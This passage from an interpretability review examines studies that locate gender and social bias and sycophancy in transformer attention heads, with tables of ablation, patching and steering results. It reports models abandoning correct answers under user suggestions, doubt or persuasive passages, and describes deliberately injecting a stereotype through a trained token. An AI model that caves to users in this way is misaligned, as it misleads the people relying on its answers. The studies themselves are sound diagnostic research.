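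In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of prompt to compare three ways of choosing heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small. Causal mediation analysis scores each head separately. Automated circuit discovery goes through the connections between components and discards those it can replace without changing the preference for the stereotyped pronoun. The third method, their own DiffMask+, learns an on/off setting for all the heads together to find a small set whose replacement changes the pronoun as much as possible and the model's other predictions as little as possible.

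Five heads ranked in the top ten under all three methods. If the top tens were random, all three would share about 0.05 heads on average, so the agreement is substantial. But all three methods used the same 5,083 sentences and the same replacement words, and swapped outputs at the last token. Their agreement shows that, given those choices, the ranking doesn't depend much on the search procedure.

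Changing the dataset seems to matter more. Chintam and colleagues found most of the heads they identified in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest the results differ because the earlier attention experiments mainly used sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations.

They then fine-tuned the chosen heads, rather than removing them, on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They measured how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart on three tests: CrowS-Pairs (gender stereotypes broadly), WinoBias (occupations), and the original profession prompts. The table gives the percentage improvement over the unaltered model, averaged over five training runs.

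| Part of GPT-2 small fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads from causal mediation | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 other heads, chosen at random | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Fine-tuning the selected heads clearly worked better than fine-tuning random ones on CrowS-Pairs, but not on WinoBias, where fine-tuning the last four layers worked best. Even the best CrowS-Pairs result lowered the share of stereotyped preferences only from 0.58 to 0.55. Fine-tuning also adds new behavior to a head, so success shows that changing the head can reduce bias, but not that the head caused the original bias.

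### DiffHeads

Han and colleagues' method, DiffHeads, applies head ablation to chat models' answers. It starts with the two prompting styles described earlier, direct and step-by-step, and a judge's labels of the resulting answers. The 2,516 questions ask the model to choose between two groups defined by race, gender, occupation, religion, age or culture.

The judge is another language model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Its instructions define a fair reply as one that refuses to choose or gives a fair explanation, and an unfair reply as one that picks a group or contains unfair content. In one of the paper's examples, a reply describes research on why women more often take on caregiving roles. The judge labels it unfair because it favours one of the two options.

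DiffHeads then scores every head on the fair answers and on the unfair ones. For head h, the score is

S_h = (1/|R|) Σ_{t∈R} max(0, (W_O^h r_t^h) · v)²

R is the set of token positions in the answer, and W_O^h r_t^h is what the head adds to the residual stream at position t. The reference direction v is an average vector for the first few tokens of the answer. The dot product is large when the head's output points the same way as v. The score sets negative products to zero, squares the rest and averages over all positions in R, so one large product counts for more than several small ones. A head with products of 3, −2 and 0 at three tokens scores 3, while a head with 1, 1 and 1 scores 1.

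Because typical scores differ between layers, Han and colleagues subtract each layer's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. For the last selection step, their diagram shows them keeping the heads that rank in the top k for unfair answers but not for fair ones. Under their formula, they keep the heads with the k highest scores, which could give a different set. DiffHeads then sets the selected heads to zero while the model writes its answer.

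S_h measures how strongly a head writes in the direction of the answer's opening words, whatever they are, and its formula does not include fairness. Only comparing the two lists can connect a head to unfair answers, and the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups of answers are otherwise similar.

The following table gives the percentage of direct answers that the judge labelled unfair. In the two-turn version, the user asks "Who do you think is more trustworthy?" and names the two groups in a second message.

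| Model and format | No heads masked | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.93 | 68.07 | 28.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.73 | 27.67 | 10.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.53 | 65.87 | 18.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.07 | 85.27 | 53.60 |

These reductions are far larger than any from random masking. They are also much larger than the 10% reduction that Yang and colleagues got from BERT's three highest-scored heads, though the two papers measure bias differently.

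This score also changes easily. Masking random heads raised Llama's score by 10 points in one format and 18 in the other, and splitting a question over two messages, with no masking, raised Qwen's from about 32% to 83%. Random masking is unlikely to have given Llama new prejudices, but it may have made the model less likely to decline such questions, which the judge would record as more unfairness. If so, a mask could also lower the score by making refusals more common.

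DiffHeads lowered Llama's accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge, although Han and colleagues say that it leaves the model's usefulness unchanged. Accuracy fell from 86.28% to 82.11% on mathematics problems and from 58.75% to 52.10% on MMLU-CF, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing among four options would score 25% on MMLU-CF, so Llama lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing. Qwen's MMLU-CF accuracy fell less, from 60.40% to 58.15%. The claim does hold for their coding test, where Llama's score went from 5.88 to 5.83.

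Another of their experiments fits their explanation poorly. They propose that direct answers activate a small group of bias heads, which stay largely dormant when the model reasons step by step. To test this, they masked heads in Qwen's last layer that ranked highly for unfair answers only. Unfairness changed by up to 18 points under direct prompts and up to 60 under step-by-step prompts. If the heads were largely dormant during step-by-step reasoning, masking them should have had less effect there. The paper also describes both changes as increases in unfairness, whereas masking the source of a bias should reduce it. Masking heads that ranked highly for fair answers only changed the score by at most 2 points under direct prompts and 7 under step-by-step prompts, so the heads chosen for unfair answers do affect the answers strongly, but it is much less clear what they contribute.

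### Step-by-step reasoning and gender bias

DiffHeads depends on step-by-step answers being much fairer than direct ones. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for gender bias in five models on four benchmarks. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and an option such as "Cannot be determined". The context never gave enough information to choose between the first two, so the last option was always correct.

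Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. On BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Llama3-8B chose the correct option 43% of the time with standard prompts and 76% with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 98.5% to 97.3% on BBQ and from 81.6% to 74.5% on StereoSet. The score of QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, fell from 85% to 68% on a benchmark of socioeconomic stereotypes.

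In the DiffHeads experiments, by contrast, step-by-step prompting cut Qwen2.5-7B's unfairness from 31.73% to 3.53%. The answer format may explain much of this difference. Han and colleagues offered two groups as answers and did not list declining as an option. Pearman and colleagues did list it, and Qwen often chose it without reasoning first. Reasoning may help mainly by giving a model the chance to generate a refusal when the prompt doesn't offer one.

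Pearman and colleagues also measured how much each attention head in three Qwen models attended to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words in StereoSet questions. Certain clusters of heads attended more to the stereotyped words when the model went on to choose the stereotype, and more to the anti-stereotyped words when it chose the anti-stereotype. When the model chose "unknown", these heads attended roughly equally to both. Step-by-step reasoning made attention more balanced overall.

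They suggest that these clusters are decisive in choosing the answer, but they didn't test this by removing heads. A head that reverses its preference whenever the answer reverses doesn't seem to store stereotypes. It may choose between the options, or only attend to one that earlier layers have already chosen.

They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states, which are the vectors in the residual stream. Each probe used hidden states from the reasoning text to predict whether the model would choose the stereotype, the anti-stereotype or "unknown". Most of the probes agreed closely with the model's eventual choice, both in layers where stereotype-related attention was strong and in layers where it was weak. Reasoning generally lowered the agreement for Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ, and raised it for Qwen2.5-32B.

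Pearman and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting has only a superficial effect and that gender bias remains in the hidden states. Their probe results don't establish the second conclusion. A probe that predicts a coming answer shows only that the hidden states already contain information about that answer, as they would in any model about to give one. To show that bias remains when the model answers "unknown", a probe would have to recover a stereotyped preference from those cases. Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that leakage between their training and test data may have inflated the results.

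The result is still evidence against the idea that a few heads contain the bias. If information about the biased choice can be read from many layers, including those where the heads show little biased attention, removing one cluster of heads may leave much of that information intact.

### When removing the located units does almost nothing

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, found components in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B that looked strongly related to stereotypes, removed them, and saw almost no change. The sentences came from StereoSet, where one item completes "The Hispanic is usually" with "dirty", "clean" or the unrelated word "paper".

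D'Souza calls the units "neurons", but many of them are single entries in a head's output vector, which has 64 entries in these models. In the first experiment, D'Souza looked for entries in GPT-2 with a much higher activation on the stereotyped word than on the other two. Some ratios were very large, including one above 700,000, but a ratio like that can arise simply because the denominator is close to zero. Zeroing the top 100 entries of each type, one at a time, lowered the likelihood of the stereotyped word by an average of 0.01% to 0.03%, and 41% to 51% of the removals raised it.

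In the second experiment, D'Souza chose entries in groups. D'Souza trained a probe on the outputs of all the heads to tell which of two sentences was the stereotyped one. The probe was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then ranked the heads by their estimated Shapley values, and ranked the individual entries within the top tenth of heads the same way. A head's Shapley value is its average contribution to the probe's accuracy when heads are added to the input one by one, in many random orders. Removing about 5% of the entries from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance.

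Zeroing the highest-ranked entries in the language model itself had very little effect on its StereoSet score, the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability (50 means no preference). The score fell from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama, about 2% and 7% of the distance to 50.

D'Souza's explanation is redundancy. If many components write the same information to the residual stream, the rest still carry it after a few hundred entries are removed. The thesis has good evidence that one alternative source is GPT-2's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any layer has acted. A probe given only these embeddings was also right 73% of the time, so the heads' outputs gave no visible advantage over the words. The probe on the heads' outputs may have learned mostly which words are insulting, and the entries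 it relied on may just pass that information along.

This suggests one reason D'Souza's results differed so much from those of Han and colleagues. D'Souza chose entries that were useful to a separate classifier, whereas DiffHeads chose heads that write in the direction of the model's own answer. A unit can be very informative to a classifier without influencing what the model does next.

The outcome measures differ just as much. D'Souza didn't have the models generate text, and the StereoSet score compares the likelihoods of two fixed sentences, neither of which is a refusal. If a mask made a chat model decline half of the questions it used to answer and changed nothing else, the DiffHeads score would fall by half and the StereoSet score would stay the same. Han and colleagues also tested chat models about seven or eight times the size of the larger model in the thesis. Neither D'Souza nor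 Han and colleagues tested their own head selection on the other's measure, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

### Injecting a known bias

All this work is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance where the bias is. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by adding a bias deliberately. The researchers add one new token to a model's vocabulary to stand for an invented country. They then train only that token's vectors, using 500 short paragraphs that express a stereotype, such as that people from the country are always late. The other four stereotypes they use are about mathematics, spicy food, bad driving and drinking.

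They then ask 100 pairs of questions, such as "People from [country] are considered what on the road?", once with the new token and once with a real country. For each head, they compute how much its output directly favours the first token of the biased answer over the first token of the neutral one:

Δlogit_h = (U W_O^h r^h)[biased] − (U W_O^h r^h)[neutral]

U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The score includes only the head's direct effect, not its effects through later components. Islam and colleagues set the highest-scoring heads to zero, usually 30 of them, and prompt the model to write about real countries. A larger language model rates the stereotyping in each text from 0 to 3. When human raters had a clear preference between two texts, the larger model agreed with them 88% of the time.

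With the injected bias and the head removal, the average rating for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 1.49 to 0.73. But the model also received an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and that instruction alone lowered the rating to 0.83. With the same instruction, removing heads selected without an injected bias lowered it to 0.67.

In a second comparison, Islam and colleagues ranked the heads without the injected instruction. About half of the highest-ranked heads were the same with and without it, so they removed only heads that appeared in just one of the two lists, 12 at a time, and compared the results with those from removing 12 random heads.

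| Model | Nothing removed | 12 random heads | 12 heads found without injection | 12 heads found with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Removing the selected heads helped more than removing random ones in every model, which is evidence that the selection works. Injecting a bias improved the selection in four of the five models. But removing random heads produced a surprisingly large share of the drop that the injection-based heads achieved, 77% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% to 44% in the other models. Reporting only the first and last columns would make the heads look far more specific than they are.

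Islam and colleagues also tested whether the heads can produce the bias. They recorded the outputs of 30 selected heads in Llama-3.2-3B while it processed prompts with the new token, and patched those outputs into the unmodified model at the last token of the prompt. The patch raised the average rating from 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 2.00 for the model with the token, so it reproduced almost three quarters of the increase.

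Few experiments on social bias test this direction, and the result is impressive. It shows that these heads can carry a trained association from a country's name to the answer, but they might do the same for any association. A useful control would be to train the token on a neutral fact, such as that people from the country live near the sea, and check whether the same heads rank highest. The patching test also has no random heads for comparison.

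BiasGym also complicates the comparison with D'Souza's results. Islam and colleagues repeated their procedure on StereoSet, and Llama3-8B's gender score fell from 75.29 to 53.17, 87% of the distance to 50. So head removal can apparently have a large effect on likelihoods as well as on written answers. How components are chosen, whether whole heads are removed and how large the model is therefore seem to matter more than the choice of benchmark. However, the StereoSet test has no random-head baseline, and the other BiasGym results suggest that it needs one.

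Removing heads again hurt general performance. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test on which MMLU-CF is based, fell from 0.68 to 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama-3.2-3B. Islam and colleagues also tried adding a single vector, computed from the difference between unbiased and biased paragraphs, to the residual stream. This reduced the five stereotypes about as well as removing heads did, with no measured loss on MMLU. On stereotypes that hadn't been used to build the vector, it did better than head removal in four of the five models. Heads may therefore not be the most natural unit for this kind of bias.

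### Removing part of a head

The losses on general tests suggest that the selected heads also do useful work. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tries to spare that work by removing only some directions from a head's output. The method, ROBIN, takes pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ in their gendered pronouns and records how each head's output changes between the two. It finds the four directions that account for most of this change, and subtracts the part of the output x that lies along them:

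x′ = x − VᵀVx

The rows of V are the four directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Any part of the head's output at right angles to all four stays unchanged.

Jahan ranked heads by how sensitive the model's predictions were to their attention weights and altered the top 20 in four small models. The main measure is 100 times the average absolute difference between the model's probabilities for the original pronoun and the swapped one. The table also gives perplexity on ordinary text (higher is worse).

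| Model | Gap: unaltered | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: ROBIN | Perplexity: unaltered | Perplexity: heads zeroed | Perplexity: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN does far less damage than zeroing whole heads. The two methods' head rankings overlap heavily, so the difference is probably due to ROBIN's gentler removal. This supports the view that a head's output mixes gender information with other information, and that removing the whole head takes out more than necessary.

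The gap is a poor measure of bias, though, because damage to the model can lower it. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.4 and "she" 0.2, the gap is 20. Halving both probabilities reduces the gap to 10, although "he" is still twice as likely. This may partly explain the low gap for DistilGPT-2 with its heads zeroed, since its perplexity more than doubled. Jahan also used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure success, and tested no random heads for comparison. On StereoSet, GPT-2's preference for stereotyped sentences rose slightly under ROBIN, from 60.16 to 61.68. Jahan therefore claims only to have found candidate locations and a measurable intervention, not a causal explanation of the bias.

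Other researchers have tried to choose better sets of heads to remove. Han and colleagues criticise FASP, a pruning method from Zayed and colleagues (2024), for scoring heads one at a time and so missing what they do as a group. But Han and colleagues' own method, DiffHeads, also scores heads separately before masking them together. Of the methods discussed here, only DiffMask+ learns the set of heads jointly, and Chintam and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2 small.

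*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that ablating four heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, slightly reduced gender bias overall. It also reports that neutralising a head biased towards one group can push predictions towards the other, so ablation can fail even when the heads are well chosen.

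## Do different misleading cues act through the same heads?

Gupta and colleagues compared four misleading cues that researchers usually treat as separate biases. In most of the models they tested on multiple-choice questions, the same few attention heads accounted for most of the flips. Other experiments suggest that some of these heads determine the answer letter whether or not the prompt contains a cue.

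### Four cues and eight heads

The first two cues are the user's suggested answer and the fake earlier answer attributed to the model, which Gupta and colleagues call a prior commitment. The third, a distractor fact, is an irrelevant statement about a wrong option. The fourth, a wrong few-shot example, shows the same question earlier in the prompt with a wrong option marked as correct. Models fine-tuned as assistants caved to all four, at rates from 4% to 98% depending on the model and the cue.

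Gupta and colleagues searched a band of middle layers, patching heads from the uncued prompt one at a time, and ranked the heads by how many flips each one reversed. They then patched the highest-ranked heads together on other flips, pooled over the four cues.

| Model | Flips reversed by 8 heads | Flips reversed by 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
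| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the flips in the first three models. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because 20% of the test flips were also used to choose the heads. In a fifth model, Gemma-2-2b, seven heads reversed 80% of the flips, but that test covered only suggested answers. Many more heads seem to contribute in Qwen-2.5-14B, where 16 heads failed to reverse 42% of the flips. It is the largest of the five models, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

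The pooled figures don't prove that the cues share heads, because the set of eight could consist of two different heads for each of the four cues. Gupta and colleagues therefore ranked the heads on three cues and tested the top eight on the fourth.

| Cue left out of the ranking | Llama-3.1-8B: flips reversed | Gemma-2-9B: flips reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Prior commitment | 98% | 60% |
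| Distractor fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong few-shot example | 93% | 69% |

Random sets of heads averaged 1% to 6%. Llama's two best heads and Gemma's three best were the same whichever cue was left out. This is strong evidence that different cues act through the same heads in these two models, although each percentage is based on only 32 to 40 flips.

Removing any one head does little. Gupta and colleagues searched 40 to 50 heads per model for the one whose mean ablation reduced caving most. In four of five models, it reduced caving by at most one percentage point more than a random head did. In OLMo-2-7B, the best head lowered caving from 58% to 48%, but accuracy without a cue also fell, from 100% to 83%. Other heads may compensate for the loss, as the name-completion experiments suggest. Mean ablation is also a weaker intervention than patching because it only removes what a head was contributing,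 while patching also supplies what the head contributed when the model answered correctly.

### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues label some heads readers and others writers. Readers attend mostly to the letter of the cued option. Patching a writer reverses many flips, and a writer's strongest attention usually falls on something other than that letter. The names suggest that readers pick up the cue and writers then turn it into an answer.

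The evidence for that sequence is thin. Gupta and colleagues used prompts with no cue to check how far a reader's attention just follows the model's choice. In two models, the readers attended most to a given wrong letter on 22% to 47% of the questions where the model chose that letter anyway, compared with 4% of the questions it answered correctly. The patching results are another reason to be cautious about the label "reader", since eight of the nine readers they list for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B reverse almost no flips when patched alone.

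They tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips. When they froze the writers at their outputs from the cued run, the same patch reversed only one, so the readers' effect passes through the writers. However, patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and only 3 with the writers frozen. The writers evidently pass on signals from many heads, including some that are not readers.

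### Heads that choose the answer

Patching can overstate how many heads different cues share. Suppose a head only writes the letter that the model has already selected. On the uncued prompt, it writes the correct letter, so copying its output into the cued run will tend to restore the correct answer, even if the head has nothing to do with how the cue works. Every cue that changes the letter would then appear to act through this head.

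At least one of the shared heads seems to work much like this. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions preceded by a passage arguing for a wrong option, with a neutral sentence in its place as the control. In Llama-3, the most influential head was L17H24 (head 24 of layer 17). Patching its output raised the probability of the correct option by about 47 percentage points on average. Patching only its attention pattern, leaving the vectors it copies unchanged, raised it by 42 points. So persuasion mostly changes where the head attends, and the head copies whichever option is there.

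Sun and colleagues also found what directs its attention. They approximated the attention score of option j as a product of three numbers:

score_j ≈ (u_q · r_T) × (u_qᵀ W_QK u_k) × (u_k · r_j)

Here r_T is the residual stream at the last token, r_j is the stream at option j, W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and u_q and u_k are two fitted directions. The first two factors are the same for every option and their product is positive, so the option with the largest u_k · r_j gets the most attention. Increasing u_k · r_j for a chosen option made the models pick it more often, while adding random vectors at right angles to u_k had a negligible effect. Heads in earlier layers appear to set this value by attending to keywords in the persuasive passage.

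L17H24 is also the strongest writer that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, the successor to Sun and colleagues' model. The two groups' strongest heads in OLMo-2-7B also match. Each Llama model has 1,024 heads, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Persuasive essays and one-line hints therefore seem to act through the same last step, but the model also uses that step to answer correctly.

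In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) designed a control that separates this last step from the effect of an opinion. For example, the correct answer is helium, which is option D, and the user says the answer is B. The control prompt contains no opinion but swaps the labels of the two options, so helium becomes B. The model's answer changes from D to B in both cases, first because of the user's opinion and then because B is now correct. A head that only carries the chosen letter should matter equally in both cases.

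Chen and colleagues patched outputs from the plain prompt into each version. In Llama-3.1-8B, the late heads, from layer 17 onwards, behaved as if they carried the answer letter, and a head's effect in one version closely predicted its effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85). Some earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and the correlation for the early heads as a whole was 0.26. Similarly, patching the whole residual stream at the last token began to undo the opinion's effect around layer 12, but had almost no effect on the label swap before layer 17.

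The heads in the early group are called opinion heads. Ablating a few of them in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

The six heads that Gupta and colleagues label as readers or writers in Llama fall on both sides of this divide, with three in layers 15 and 16 and three in layers 17, 18 and 20. Some of the sharing between their four cues is therefore expected of any prompt that changes the answer letter, and they acknowledge that their heads may overlap with answer-selection heads. The more interesting claim is that different cues also *enter* through the same early heads. Chen and colleagues tested only what a user says, so their results don't show whether a distractor fact or a mislabelled example takes the same route. Running the label-swap control on all four cues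 would test this directly.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the layers before the reader heads matter. They compared the versions of Tulu-3-8B from before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning. The later version responded more strongly to cues. When each version ran with the other's attention patterns in layers 10 to 15, its response to suggested answers moved about 72% of the way to the other's level. In OLMo-2-7B, it moved about 61% of the way. Adjusting only the attention that Tulu's reader heads paid to the cue did not move the response towards the other version's.

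Gupta and colleagues decided before this experiment that the six chosen layers should move the response more than twice as far as any control set. Tulu did not meet this criterion, because random sets that happened to include layer 17, which contains L17H24, moved the response 63% to 74% of the way. A second round of random sets that avoided the relevant layers moved it less than 30% of the way. The appendix lists 13 preset criteria that the results failed to meet, and the log of those criteria has no independent timestamps. Reporting the failures is useful, but the account of how training strengthens the circuit is less well supported than the basic patching result.

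### Free answers and "Are you sure?"

If many of the shared heads carry answer letters, they should matter less when there are no letters. Gupta and colleagues tested this on open trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. In Gemma-2-2b, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the flips, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the circuit had reversed 92% of the flips on multiple-choice questions, but on the open questions it reversed only 4 of 56, one more than the best random set.

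Chen and colleagues are more optimistic that different cues act through the same early heads. Eight of the ten most influential opinion heads were the same for multiple-choice and free-form questions. Eight of ten also matched when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for instance calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The overlap was the same when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had replied. This is good evidence that the heads respond to more than a repeated letter or word. But overlap between rankings doesn't measure how much of the bias the heads account for, so it is compatible with the small free-form effects Gupta and colleagues measured.

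The match was weaker when the user expressed doubt without naming an alternative ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Only four of the top ten heads were the same, and the correlation with the original effects fell to 0.27. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of pressure uses a distinct set of heads. "Partly distinct" would be more accurate, since two random top tens from the 544 heads in the Llama layers they ranked would share only about 0.2 heads on average. They also propose that the new heads suppress the model's first answer. Probes could decode the correct answer from several of these heads, which is consistent with that role but also with others.

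Gupta and colleagues found a similar partial overlap. Patching their reader and writer heads reversed 75% of the cases in which Gemma-2-2b gave up its answer after a challenge, and 44% of such cases in Llama. The Llama result was just below the 50% criterion they had set. Patching random heads reversed at most 3%. In Llama, the entire effect came from the writer heads.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, took a different approach to the same kind of doubt. They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish dialogues in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept it. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes, which means they shifted each head's output along its probe's direction, away from sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after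 the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the selected heads worked best in both models, but in Llama a random direction achieved about a third of the reduction. The advantage of steering the selected heads was also smaller on other questions. On MMLU, steering lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, and the written instruction lowered it to 58.3%.

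As in D'Souza's experiments, an accurate probe didn't guarantee an effect on the model. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction didn't reduce sycophancy. The labelled dialogues also differ in wording. In the paper's example, the model apologises when it gives in and politely disagrees when it doesn't, so a probe may partly detect apologies.

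Genadi and colleagues also found that the heads with the best probes attended more to the user's doubt and the model's own apology than the heads with the worst probes did. They treat this as a correlation. They didn't test suggested answers or distractor facts, so the result doesn't show that the same heads would respond to those cues.

### Shared heads, separate directions

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, had reached a conclusion in July that seems to contradict the later work on heads. They studied seven cues in five model families and computed a direction for each cue from the vectors at the last token:

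d = (μ_flip − μ_resist) / ‖μ_flip − μ_resist‖

μ_flip is the average vector on cued prompts where the model gave in, and μ_resist is the average where it kept the correct answer. Each cue's direction helped to predict flips on datasets that had played no part in computing it. Subtracting it while the model answered restored 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

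The directions for different cues were often dissimilar, as measured by the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine between the directions for a suggested answer and a prior commitment ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. In Qwen, four cues had closely aligned directions, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.85, but in Llama the directions for those four were no more alike than those for other cues.

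These results are compatible with shared heads, because a head can write different vectors in response to different cues, and the vector at the last token also contains the output of every other component. The two studies make different comparisons as well. The directions separate cued prompts that succeed from those that fail, so they may reflect how hard the questions were. Patching compares a cued prompt with the same question without the cue.

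The cues also overlapped more in their effects than in their geometry. At a stronger setting in Llama, subtracting a cue's own direction restored, on average, 29.2% of the answers that the cue had flipped. Subtracting another cue's direction restored 21.9%, about three quarters as much, while subtracting a random direction restored 0.8%.

The July paper also attributes susceptibility largely to alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, because four of five base models almost never flipped. In October, Gupta and colleagues suggested that chat formatting may explain this. Most base models rarely answer correctly in a chat format they weren't trained on, so they have few correct answers to abandon. On matched questions in plain text, the Llama-3.1-8B base model caved 75% of the time, compared with 58% for its assistant version. Copying the base model's query and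 output weights for the reader and writer heads into an assistant model barely changed how often it caved, from 80% to 81–82%. Fine-tuning the base model on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples without misleading cues made it cave in chat format at least as often as a fully fine-tuned assistant. Patching eight heads found in Llama's assistant version undid 54% to 73% of the new flips. The evidence therefore favours the view that the heads exist before alignment and that assistant training brings them into use in chat format, although training may still change other parts of the model.

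### The cost of ignoring cues

A shared mechanism raises the hope of fixing several biases at once. Gupta and colleagues tried multiplying the model's attention to the cue by a factor λ. If a head gives the cue a share a of its attention, the new share is

a′ = λa / (λa + 1 − a)

With λ = 0.1, a head that placed half of its attention on the cue now places about 9% there. In Gemma-2-2b, this change lowered the rate of choosing the cued wrong option from 84% to 31%. The rate without any cue was 14%, so the change removed 75% of the increase that the cue had caused.

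It also removed most of the benefit of correct cues. When the user suggested the right answer, accuracy was 98% with normal attention and 57% with the cue fully blocked. At λ = 0.1, accuracy was 67%, so the intervention removed 76% of the accuracy the cue had added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 85% of the added caving and 60% of the added accuracy.

This intervention acts on every head in every layer, so its results don't show the side effects of changing only the shared heads. It also requires knowing which words are the cue. But the trade-off is probably hard to avoid with any method that only weakens a suggestion's influence, because the sentence "I think the answer is B" doesn't indicate whether B is right.

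Sun and colleagues tried a more selective change. They trained a small correction to the keys of L17H24 and similar heads, which they call decision heads, so that attention would favour the correct option over the one the passage argued for. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models, and the models kept about 95% to 96% of their correct answers on neutral prompts. Those prompts contained no argument, so the test doesn't show whether the corrected models could still learn from a passage that argued for the right answer.

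### Anchoring and framing

Few studies examine single heads or features in anchoring and framing. Owusu and colleagues' slot-machine experiments come closest for anchoring, and their results favour looking for connections rather than whole components. *CogBias* looks for directions in the activations, which don't identify a particular head.

Comparing attention weights can suggest which heads contribute to a bias, but it is easy to mistake for localisation. Heads that attend more to an anchor when it shifts the estimate are only candidates until someone changes their outputs and checks whether the shift changes too. The same is true of the heads that link "nurse" to "she".

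The other method is attribution to parts of the prompt. A researcher can delete the anchor, the question or the instructions in turn and measure how much the answer changes. This may show that the anchor has a large effect, but it doesn't identify which heads produce that effect, because any head that receives information from the anchor could be responsible.

Framing is harder to study with this section's methods. Suppose one prompt says an operation has a 90% survival rate, and the paired prompt says it has a 10% death rate. Neither prompt is uncued, and neither choosing nor refusing the operation is an error, so there is no obvious way to define a flip. A researcher could still patch heads between the two prompts and measure how much the model's preference for the operation changes.

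One could compare anchoring with misleading cues more directly by ranking heads on suggested answers and then patching the top eight on anchored prompts, using numerical options as Owusu and colleagues do. None of the studies of shared cue heads included this test.

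## How are sparse autoencoder features matched to a bias?

Researchers usually start by looking for features whose activity differs between bias-susceptible and control inputs. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features for a single layer, so testing them one by one is less practical than testing the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The features found this way are candidates and still need causal tests.

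### Choosing a dictionary and a layer

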